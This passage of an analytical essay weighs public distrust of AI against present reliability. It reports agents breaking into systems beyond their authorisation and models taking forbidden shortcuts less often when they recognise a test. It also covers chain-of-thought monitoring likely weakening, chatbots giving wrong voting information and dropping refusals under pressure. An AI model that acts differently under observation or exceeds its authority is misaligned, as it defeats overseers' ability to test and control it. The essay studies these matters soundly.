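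A more serious criticism is that the word hides what people did. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that managers at OpenAI set the agents' goals and chose the safeguards, some of which the company had deliberately loosened for this work. They see no evidence that the agents were beyond control. They also warn that investigators who ask why the model behaved as it did, instead of what managers decided, could make the company's defence for it.

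If they are right, the incident is an ordinary case of corporate negligence and has little to do with fear of superhuman AI. However, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who previously worked at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that companies had run tests like this for years. In his view, the difference was that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. Both explanations can be true, because a poorly contained test is more dangerous with a more capable model, and the company is responsible for containing it in either case.

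The incidents therefore justify some distrust today. They are evidence against giving current agents long, unsupervised tasks where a shortcut could hurt someone, and evidence about how well two companies contained their own systems. They provide almost no evidence about a chatbot that translates letters, because it has no opportunity to break into anything.

They are weaker evidence about the distant future. Small failures can lead engineers to prevent larger ones. Frequent boiler explosions in the nineteenth century led to inspections and design codes that made later, more powerful boilers safer. But engineers could always see that a boiler had exploded. People can learn from AI failures in the same way only if they notice them, and the institute's findings suggest that this is getting harder.

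### When passing a test proves little

Developers test a model before release to find out how it will behave afterwards. These tests are less reliable if the model can recognise them and behaves differently as a result. This gives people particular reason to worry if they fear a future AI that hides its intentions until it is powerful enough to act on them, because such an AI would pass the tests.

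Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a new model behaves well only when someone is testing it, and a 98 percent chance that it always behaves well. The model then passes a safety test that both kinds of model pass 99 percent of the time.

Of 10,000 models in the same position, about 200 would behave well only under test, and 198 of them would pass. The other 9,800 would behave well throughout, and 9,702 of them would pass. Models that behave well only under test would therefore make up 198 of the 9,900 passes, or 2 percent. That is the same share as before the test, so the developer would have learned nothing about this danger. Running the same test a hundred times would not help, since each round would remove the same proportion of both kinds.

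The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of test-only models ÷ pass rate of well-behaved models)

In the example, the two pass rates are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 98. A test is informative only if the rates differ. If half of the test-only models passed, a pass would reduce the chance that a model is test-only from 2 percent to about 1 percent. If a tenth passed, the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent.

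The example gives no reason to think that the model is dangerous. The chance that it is remains 2 percent after the test, and someone who started at one in a million should stay there. The test result is just not reassuring, like the record of the woman in D'Cruz's example who never had the option of breaking her word.

If the developer told the public that the model was safe because it had passed, that claim would have no support where this particular danger is concerned. The developer would be misleading people if it knew this, and incompetent in one respect if it didn't. Either would be a reason to distrust the developer, even if the model behaved perfectly well.

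Real tests are probably more informative than the one in the example, but researchers disagree about how much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to take a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. A tester who saw only the 7 percent figure would have underestimated Fable 5.2's tendency to take the shortcut almost fivefold. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

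Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. It examined internal signals in Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated situations and concluded that in 43 percent of them, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 36 percent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, welcomes the measurement but complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct for the awareness without knowing how much it changed the behaviour and in which direction.

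Other evidence suggests that tests can make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

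These findings conflict less than they appear to. In the added sentence, peralice told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test and hinted that the test was about its behaviour. By Hsu and Arnesen's account, the hint may have mattered more than the statement that it was in a test. If so, developers should worry most about tests whose purpose is easy to guess, such as those with an obvious temptation.

Developers also get evidence from reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, examining its internal computations, and watching what it does once people are using it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems but that their foundations are likely to erode. It lists more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about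 whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence.

The weakness of such tests matters much less for everyday tasks. When the goods arrive, the importer finds out whether her chatbot translated the letter correctly, so she does not depend on a laboratory's simulation. Developers simulate situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a model getting the chance to disable its own monitoring. Ordinary users have no record of their own for those situations, so they depend almost entirely on what developers and outside evaluators tell them.

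### Companies that build what they call dangerous

Several heads of AI companies have warned that their technology could be catastrophic, and they are still building it. To many people, it looks as if these executives either do not believe their own warnings, which would make them dishonest, or believe them and do not care what happens to everyone else.

Another possibility is that an executive sincerely believes that superintelligence is dangerous, that somebody will build it anyway, and that it would be worse if only careless people did. Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021. The belief could be mistaken, and it conveniently lets the executive carry on with profitable work, but it can still be sincere.

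On Hawley's account, distrusting these companies makes sense only if they have a commitment that they might not meet. None of the leading companies has promised not to build superintelligence, so they break no promise by continuing to try. They may still be doing wrong, just as a man who announces that he will drive at twice the speed limit, and then does so, endangers people even though he keeps his word.

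But people can acquire commitments without making promises. A firm that stores explosives next to a town has a duty to take care not to harm the residents, even if it never promised to. When a company warns that its product could kill people, it becomes harder for the company to deny that it has a similar duty, and it cannot later claim that nobody could have known. Because the warning is honest, it counts in the company's favour on one of the three kinds of fault, dishonesty. It also sets the standard for judging the company on the other two, incompetence and lack of concern for others.

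In September 2026, some of these companies called for a slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) sets out their positions. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan. He wanted leading companies to give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted governments to regulate AI, and democracies to coordinate with each other and eventually with authoritarian states. He admitted that getting China to cooperate would be difficult. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman supported "pacing", meaning progress that stays rapid but is slower than it could be. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

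A company can call for a joint slowdown and keep working at full speed without being hypocritical. The captain of a fishing boat may ask for a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one, because if he stopped alone, the other boats would catch the fish he left. We can judge his sincerity by whether he supports a real limit that would cost him money. However, the comparison is somewhat too generous to the companies, because the captain is helping to deplete a stock of fish, while the companies say that they may be endangering people who never agreed to it.

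Calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that a company deserves trust, because they are easy to make and might even benefit a company that is already ahead. Specific commitments are better evidence because outsiders can check them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving evaluators the kind of access that Amodei described. If the companies give evaluators badges but exclude them from important meetings, the broken commitment will be much stronger grounds for distrust than a general suspicion of technology executives.

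Zuckerberg's position raises a difficulty for the commitment account. ABC News describes his vision of AI's future as more optimistic, and someone who does not expect a catastrophe is not a hypocrite for building AI quickly. If trust depended only on keeping explicit promises, a company could become more trustworthy by making none. The duty of care avoids this result because it applies to anyone whose work exposes others to serious danger, even if they think the danger is exaggerated. If Zuckerberg has underestimated the danger, his fault would be poor judgement, and the evidence for it would have to come from the facts about AI, not from his disagreement with his rivals.

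### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides evidence both for and against distrust. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular step. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

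Stopping work is expensive for a company in a race, so OpenAI's pause is better evidence of concern for safety than any statement. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to start again, and it had been much slower to stop earlier in the year. Nguyen and colleagues, using the company's own disclosures, count about nine weeks between the first warning signs in the Hugging Face affair and the end of the experiments. The pause may mean that OpenAI learned from this, but one pause is not enough to establish a habit.

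The safety cases are useful only if their evidence is reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of those cases. So far the company has relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out, and the study indicates that this will get harder as models become more intelligent. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result, but the result implies that part of the support for its future safety claims is likely to weaken, and the public can reasonably ask what will replace it.

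In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' accounts. The company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

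Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but the public evidence does not support a conclusion that firm. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did. A company that had dismissed people for leaking might keep the details private, and so might one that wanted to silence critics, so OpenAI's silence does not show which happened. An independent reviewer who read the investigation's findings could tell, and people who are undecided have good reason to ask for such a review.

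The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI was right to make them. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about their case has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Outside evaluators learn a great deal from employees who are willing to tell them where to look. If employees now think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, OpenAI's promise of access is less useful than it was in September, whatever the company intended.

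Most of this evidence would also count for or against a ladder maker. A ladder maker that ignored warnings for nine weeks or dismissed its safety inspectors in unclear circumstances would have to explain itself too. The prospect of superhuman AI makes it much more important to get an explanation, because misplaced trust could do so much harm, but it does not make an AI company any more likely to be lying.

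### Precaution without distrust

People often take precautions against harm without suspecting anyone. Blood banks test every donation, including those from regular donors they believe are completely honest. Surgical teams count their sponges before closing a wound, and surgeons aren't insulted by the count. People take such precautions because of how likely and how bad an outcome is, whereas distrust is a response to a fault in somebody.

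The risk of an AI failure can justify precautions even when the company is honest and competent, because honest and competent people also build things that fail. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that would cost $10 billion. The average yearly loss is $10 million. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $5 million a year on average, so it is worth buying for $1 million whether or not the company is honest.

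By the same reasoning, a company cannot answer a demand for safeguards by pointing to its good character, and it does not admit fault by accepting them. Amodei was not inviting the public to distrust Anthropic when he proposed letting outside evaluators into its offices. Someone can favour compulsory testing, incident reporting and limits on what AI agents may do unsupervised while thinking well of every company involved.

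Safeguards do not entitle a company to trust either. Paaßen and colleagues observe that guidelines for trustworthy AI usually list requirements for the system, such as robustness, privacy and transparency, apparently on the assumption that people will trust any system that meets them all. People might reasonably refuse to trust the health insurer's scoring program even though it is certified.

Distrust does affect which precautions make sense. A regulator may be able to rely on an honest company's own accident reports, but it needs inspectors for a company that has hidden accidents before. This is why it is useful to separate distrust from fear of catastrophe. A person who treats her fear as if it were evidence of dishonesty will demand inspectors everywhere and will be unable to tell which companies need them most.

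### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If a small chance of catastrophe can justify safeguards, a minute chance of a large enough catastrophe might seem to justify anything. Suppose that human extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, and that banning all computers would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 lives saved on average, which looks like a good reason to ban computers. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However little the man believes him, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

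One reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging is that people who worry about superhuman AI do not usually think the chance of disaster is minute. A 2 percent chance is well above the yearly chance that any particular house will burn down, and it is reasonable for homeowners to buy fire insurance. This reply works only for people with grounds for a figure of that size. Anyone who defends drastic measures by saying that the chance "cannot be zero" is making the mugger's argument that a large enough harm justifies action however unlikely it is.

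Precaution also carries very small chances of disaster. A ban on computers might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from a plague or an asteroid. If Bostrom is right that any really great future depends on superintelligence, a permanent ban might be as bad as a catastrophe. Without evidence about either possibility, there is no reason to act on one and ignore the other. An argument for precaution therefore needs evidence that the feared outcome is more likely than a comparable loss caused by precaution, and that the proposed measure would make the feared outcome less likely.

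Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. This answers the mugger's argument, but it also lets people ignore small risks that add up. Suppose everyone may ignore risks below one in a million, and a thousand laboratories each run an experiment with a one in two million chance of causing a disaster. Each laboratory ignores its own risk, yet the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is about one in 2,000. The rule would therefore have to apply to an industry's total risk instead of each company's share.

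Philosophers still disagree about how small a chance is too small to matter, and none of these replies settles the question. But the case for many of the precautions now proposed for AI does not depend on the answer. Letting evaluators into a laboratory or reporting serious incidents costs little compared with what the companies spend, and governments can drop either rule if it proves useless. A worldwide halt would cost far more and might be hard to reverse, so its supporters need a better estimate of the danger.

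How a company responds to an easy precaution can be evidence about the company. A driver may object to a ban on all cars simply because he has weighed the benefits and harms. But if he refuses a free ten-minute brake check, his passengers have reason to wonder about him as well as the brakes.

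## Separating long-run worries from present reliability

The importer wonders whether her chatbot translated the supplier's letter correctly. This is a concern about present reliability, meaning how often and how badly current systems fail at what people use them for. She also fears that AI will one day escape human control. This is a long-run worry because it concerns systems that do not yet exist and effects that nobody has seen at the scale she fears.

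### How often models guess

Present reliability is easier to study than long-run worries, since researchers can give a model thousands of questions and count its mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The test measures how many facts a model can recall and what the model does when it cannot recall one.

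The firm reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. It varies widely among the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

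The first of these figures is the share of questions GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly out of those it didn't get right, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrong on 59 percent of the remaining 40 and leaves the rest unanswered. It gives about 84 answers, of which about 24, or 28 percent, are wrong. The second guesses wrong on only 4 percent of the 40, so it gives about 62 answers, of which fewer than two, or about 3 percent, are wrong.

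A user would have to doubt more than a quarter of the first model's answers but could believe nearly all of the second's. However, the second model would leave 38% of questions unanswered, compared with 16% for the first.

Models guess partly because of how developers have tested them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that most tests give credit for correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which rewards a model for attempting every question. When the firm launched its own test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

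The leading models now do much better than that, but their rates do not improve steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra. Two months later it was up to 59 percent in GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate can also depend on how long a model is set to work on its answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent on its high setting and 4 percent on medium.

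The test questions are also harder than most questions people ask AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October and removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. A model that gets 17 percent of these questions wrong would probably make far fewer mistakes on simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is.

### Knowing more and guessing less

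A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much, since a useless model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent.

The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The share of questions that each model gets wrong follows from the published figures. The last column of the table shows the score if a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

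| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Score if errors count five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 38 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model, but it guesses wrongly on about 57 percent of the questions it cannot answer correctly, almost as high a rate as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Claude Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 only because it can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess at.

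Opus 5.5 and Argon have almost the same net score, but they suit different people. A novelist who wants ideas about life in medieval Lisbon would do better with Opus 5.5, because a wrong answer does her little harm, especially if an editor will check the facts. A nurse who needs a fact and has nobody to ask would be safer with Argon. If she gets no answer, she knows to look it up, but she would have no warning that a confident answer was wrong.

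Whether Opus 5.5 or Argon is more reliable depends on the use, and in particular on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 answers about 17 more correctly than Argon and about 15 more incorrectly. Argon is therefore the better choice once a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a correct answer does good.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

A test of recall cannot show how well a chatbot does a particular job. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of what chatbots told voters. The researchers took common questions about 63 close races from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them word for word to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features.

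*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the AI answers about how to vote in a sample from October were outdated or factually wrong. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9 percent of all the answers could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or leave out a required step. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

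The average combines products with very different error rates. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three on these questions, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. When the researchers asked some of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

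The companies' replies appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through that interface against those on the website and found them comparable. If so, Anthropic's explanation fails, but the comparison was internal. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

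OpenAI complained about an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That description fits a smaller test by NPR much better than it fits the nonprofit's questions, which were ordinary search phrases. NPR's reporters posed as a liberal and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots which candidates to choose. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all except Gemini gave both supposed voters lists of candidates.

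NPR's test revealed a different fault from the nonprofit's. Even if everything in their lists was true, the chatbots had not kept to their own refusal. Anthropic replied that Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, and that people rarely ask Claude whom to vote for. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of a week's conversations, found such requests in about 0.01 percent of US conversations.

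That point is fair for voting advice, but not for deadlines and polling places. In the same week, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. By Election Day the share was above 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People therefore asked most often when they had the least time to discover a mistake. Anthropic also found that they were more likely to want help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as a race for judge. Most voters have little other information about those contests.

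### Relying on a model for a task

Claude models are among the best at recalling facts on Artificial Analysis' test, but Claude did worst on voting rules among the products that the nonprofit singled out. Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so a system can recall many facts and still give last year's deadline. Anyone who chose a chatbot for its general reputation could therefore have ended up with the wrong one for voting questions.

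Whether reliance is justified therefore depends on the model and the task. A voter in October had good reason not to rely on Claude alone for a registration deadline, but no reason from this study to stop using it to shorten an email. She could also have relied on it partly, by following its link to the state's election office and reading the date there.

What people would use instead also matters. In another test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either. Someone who abandons a chatbot because it is sometimes wrong, and then believes the first search result, may end up worse informed.

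In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a panel of testers judged about half of the answers from several AI models to be inaccurate. One model's output included the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. Chatbots have very likely improved since 2024, but the difference between that half and the later study's seventh doesn't measure by how much, because the two studies used different questions and counted errors differently. Proof News counted an answer as inaccurate if most of the testers thought so, while the later researchers looked for mistakes in stated facts.

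The importer can count the chatbot's mistakes herself. If a bilingual friend checks 50 of her old letters and finds one mistake, in a greeting, she has decent evidence that she can rely on the chatbot for routine letters. She would still be wise to confirm prices and quantities on a large order. She would also have to check again after the company replaced the model, since a new version can be worse at a particular task.

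### Five questions for sorting a worry

Nobody can do a count like this for superintelligence. That does not make worries about it worthless, but it changes what would count as a good reason for them. Five questions help to tell what kind of worry someone has:

1. Does the system exist?
2. Has anyone observed the failure?
3. Does the probability come from counted cases or from a theoretical model?
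4. What evidence would change it?
5. Who can act on it?

Someone can test an existing AI system, and its users can reasonably demand to see the results. People assessing a system that does not exist have to reason from trends, theory and the behaviour of weaker systems.

An observed failure shows that a problem is possible, but not that it is common. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". That case alone is not enough to estimate how many of the hiring tools on sale that year also discriminated.

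To calculate the probability of a failure from individual cases, researchers have to know how many times it could have happened. The nonprofit's 13.9 percent is a counted probability because the researchers knew how many answers they had checked. The estimates of whether AI will accelerate its own development come from a theoretical model, in which a small change to one exponent completely changes the result. Counted figures are not always better, because they describe the past and become misleading when a company changes the product. Theoretical models can also be very good, as when an engineer calculates how much weight a new bridge will bear before anyone drives across it.

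The question about evidence matters because a worry that no evidence could change is no longer a judgement about AI. Evidence should be able to weaken the worry as well as strengthen it. Someone might say that a record of safe behaviour would not reassure her, because a dangerous system would behave safely too. She can still name something that would reassure her, such as a reliable way of examining a model's internal computations.

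The last question is what to do. A worried person who can act alone may not need anyone's permission or agreement, but if only a government can act, her worry is a reason to vote or campaign.

The table applies the questions to four worries.

| | Wrong drug dose from a chatbot | Biased hiring tool | Agents acting without authorisation | Superintelligent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the system exist?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
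| **Has anyone observed the failure?** | Models give wrong answers to health questions in tests | Yes | Yes | No, only much smaller failures with some of the same features |
| **Where does the probability come from?** | Counts, for a given model and type of question | Counts, if someone compares outcomes between groups | Counts in tests; in ordinary use, incidents without a known total | Theoretical models and expert judgement |
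| **What would change it?** | An audit of answers against a pharmacist's | A comparison of equally qualified applicants | Incident rates per task, from companies and independent testers | How oversight and self-improvement develop as systems become more capable |
| **Who can act?** | Patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers | Employers, vendors, courts, regulators | Developers, the firms that use agents, regulators | Developers and governments, probably in several countries |

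The first two worries are both about present systems, but people discover the failures in different ways. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose in a single answer, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether a program was biased against her, because the bias shows only across many applicants. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women to the next stage. Any one of the 80 rejected women might have been rejected by a fair tool too. But women pass at two-thirds the rate of men, below the four-fifths that American regulators adopted as a warning sign in 1978. So a present harm can also be invisible to the people it affects, and someone with access to the records has to look for it.

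### Agents and the line between present and future

Unauthorised action by AI agents is both a present reliability problem and a long-run worry. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were failures of existing systems, but they were also small-scale versions of what people fear from superintelligence.

In a test based on one of those incidents, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards the company adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

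A firm choosing an agent can use this as product information. It suggests that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks where an agent might overstep, just as a hallucination rate helps someone choose a chatbot for factual questions.

The same result also bears on the fear that superintelligent agents would be uncontrollable. The more capable model exceeded its authority less often, which counts against the simplest version of that fear. The result also shows that a developer can greatly reduce a specific failure after noticing it.

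A result of zero failures is stronger evidence when there are more trials. If a model exceeded its authority in 3 percent of such tasks, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in 100 trials. If the true rate were one in 10,000, 100 trials would almost certainly show no failures, but a million tasks would produce about 100. That might be acceptable for an agent that summarises documents, but it would not be for one with access to a power grid.

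OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about. A good result is therefore weaker evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen, which are what worry people most about superintelligence.

Present concerns and long-run worries therefore differ in degree. They range from failures that people can count today in the systems they use to a takeover by a system that nobody has built. A record of existing failures becomes less informative as the systems it is meant to predict become more capable, have more freedom to act, or work in less familiar conditions. Where a worry falls in this range should affect how confident people are in their estimates and which remedies they consider.

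### Why speculative does not mean improbable

Critics often call fear of superintelligence "speculative". The word is accurate if it means that the case for the fear rests on argument rather than a count of past events, but readers can easily take it to mean "unlikely". Whether something has happened before does not determine how likely it is. Death by lightning is thoroughly documented and very unlikely. At the start of 1969 nobody had ever landed on the Moon, yet it was quite likely that someone soon would.

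There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely superintelligence is to destroy its makers, so the probability is unknown and may be low. Treating this lack of data as a reason for alarm is a mistake. People who think the probability is high still have to give an argument that others can examine step by step.

Speculation should affect how readily people change their minds. Suppose two engineers both think that an agent will fail 2 percent of tasks. One has seen it fail 200 of 10,000 tasks. The other bases her estimate on a theory, which she trusts about as much as she would trust a record of one failure in 50 tasks. They then see the agent fail 10 of 100 new tasks. The first engineer's combined record is 210 failures in 10,100 tasks, so his estimate stays close to 2 percent. The second engineer's is equivalent to 11 failures in 150 tasks, so her estimate rises to about 7 percent.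 If the agent had succeeded at all 100 tasks, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.7 percent, while his would still have barely changed.

People with views about superintelligence are in the second engineer's position, and often in a worse one, because they cannot run 100 trials of a takeover. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well companies control their current agents, whether researchers can still understand how models reach their decisions, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Someone who put the danger at 2 percent two years ago and has neither raised nor lowered that estimate since has probably not been following this evidence.

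An AI failure that happens today can still be trivial. If a chatbot invents the name of a minor character in a novel, anyone can verify the error, but almost nobody needs to care about it. How certain a harm is and how bad it would be are separate questions, and sensible priorities take account of both, as well as how much difference anyone can make.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

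Some critics accept that the two kinds of worry are different but argue that they compete. They say every headline about human extinction draws attention away from people who have already lost a job, a loan or a benefit because of a faulty program. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, made this case, and Richards and colleagues made a similar one in their essay on extinction. Critics also suspect that AI companies would rather discuss a hypothetical machine than answer for the products they sell.

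This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from looking at the data first and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

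Hoes and Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its potential benefits. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about catastrophe should have been less worried about those harms.

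The catastrophic headlines about AI made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate ones, so it seems most people can worry about both. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones to begin with.

This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes the public care less about present harms. The sample was large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in some other way that hid an effect. But participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, and years of dramatic coverage might have a different effect, perhaps by making ordinary failures seem dull. The experiments also predate the incidents and mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which may have made superhuman AI seem less remote.

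A more important limit is that worry is not scarce in the way that time and money are. A participant can say that she is very concerned about both bias and extinction, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings on AI cannot spend all ten on each. A newspaper has a limited number of reporters, and a foundation that funds research on takeover cannot give the same money to a group that audits hiring tools. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how such institutions divide their resources, so the distraction claim could still be true of a parliament even if it is false of public opinion.

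Researchers could also test whether long-run worries crowd out attention to present failures among committees and funders. They could compare how committees divided their hearings before and after a wave of warnings about extinction, or track what happened to grants for work on bias when new donors arrived to pay for work on takeover. Attention to today's failures could equally crowd out preparation for later ones. Some measures would help with both present and future problems. A law that made companies report unauthorised actions by their AI agents would help the businesses that agents are damaging now, and would provide some of the missing figures on whether the problem is growing.

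The experiments also leave open whether reading about extinction made people trust the chatbots on their phones less, a question that matters more for distrust than the worries Hoes and Gilardi measured. Fear could make people doubt unrelated products without reducing their concern about present harms. A study of that effect would have to ask the same participants what they were willing to rely on.

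## Whether the public has good grounds for its distrust

The last premise of the argument from fear to distrust is that the public has good enough grounds for its beliefs about AI, not just that those beliefs are true. Polls record what people believe and whom they distrust, but pollsters rarely ask why, so polls provide only part of the evidence needed to assess this premise.

### What people fear and whom they distrust

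Americans who fear AI mostly fear what other people will do with it. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were concerned about human survival. Fifty-two percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

Americans also distrust the people in charge of AI. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most of those had none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. In March, 74 percent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

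The same March poll found that 76 percent thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. That figure may overstate public distrust, because 49 percent chose "only some of the time", which is a fair description of chatbots that are accurate on some subjects and unreliable on others. About half of Americans use AI to research topics they are curious about, so many people rely on it without fully trusting it.

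Other polls from the autumn found similar worries. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that about eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News found that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 17 percent thought it almost certain.

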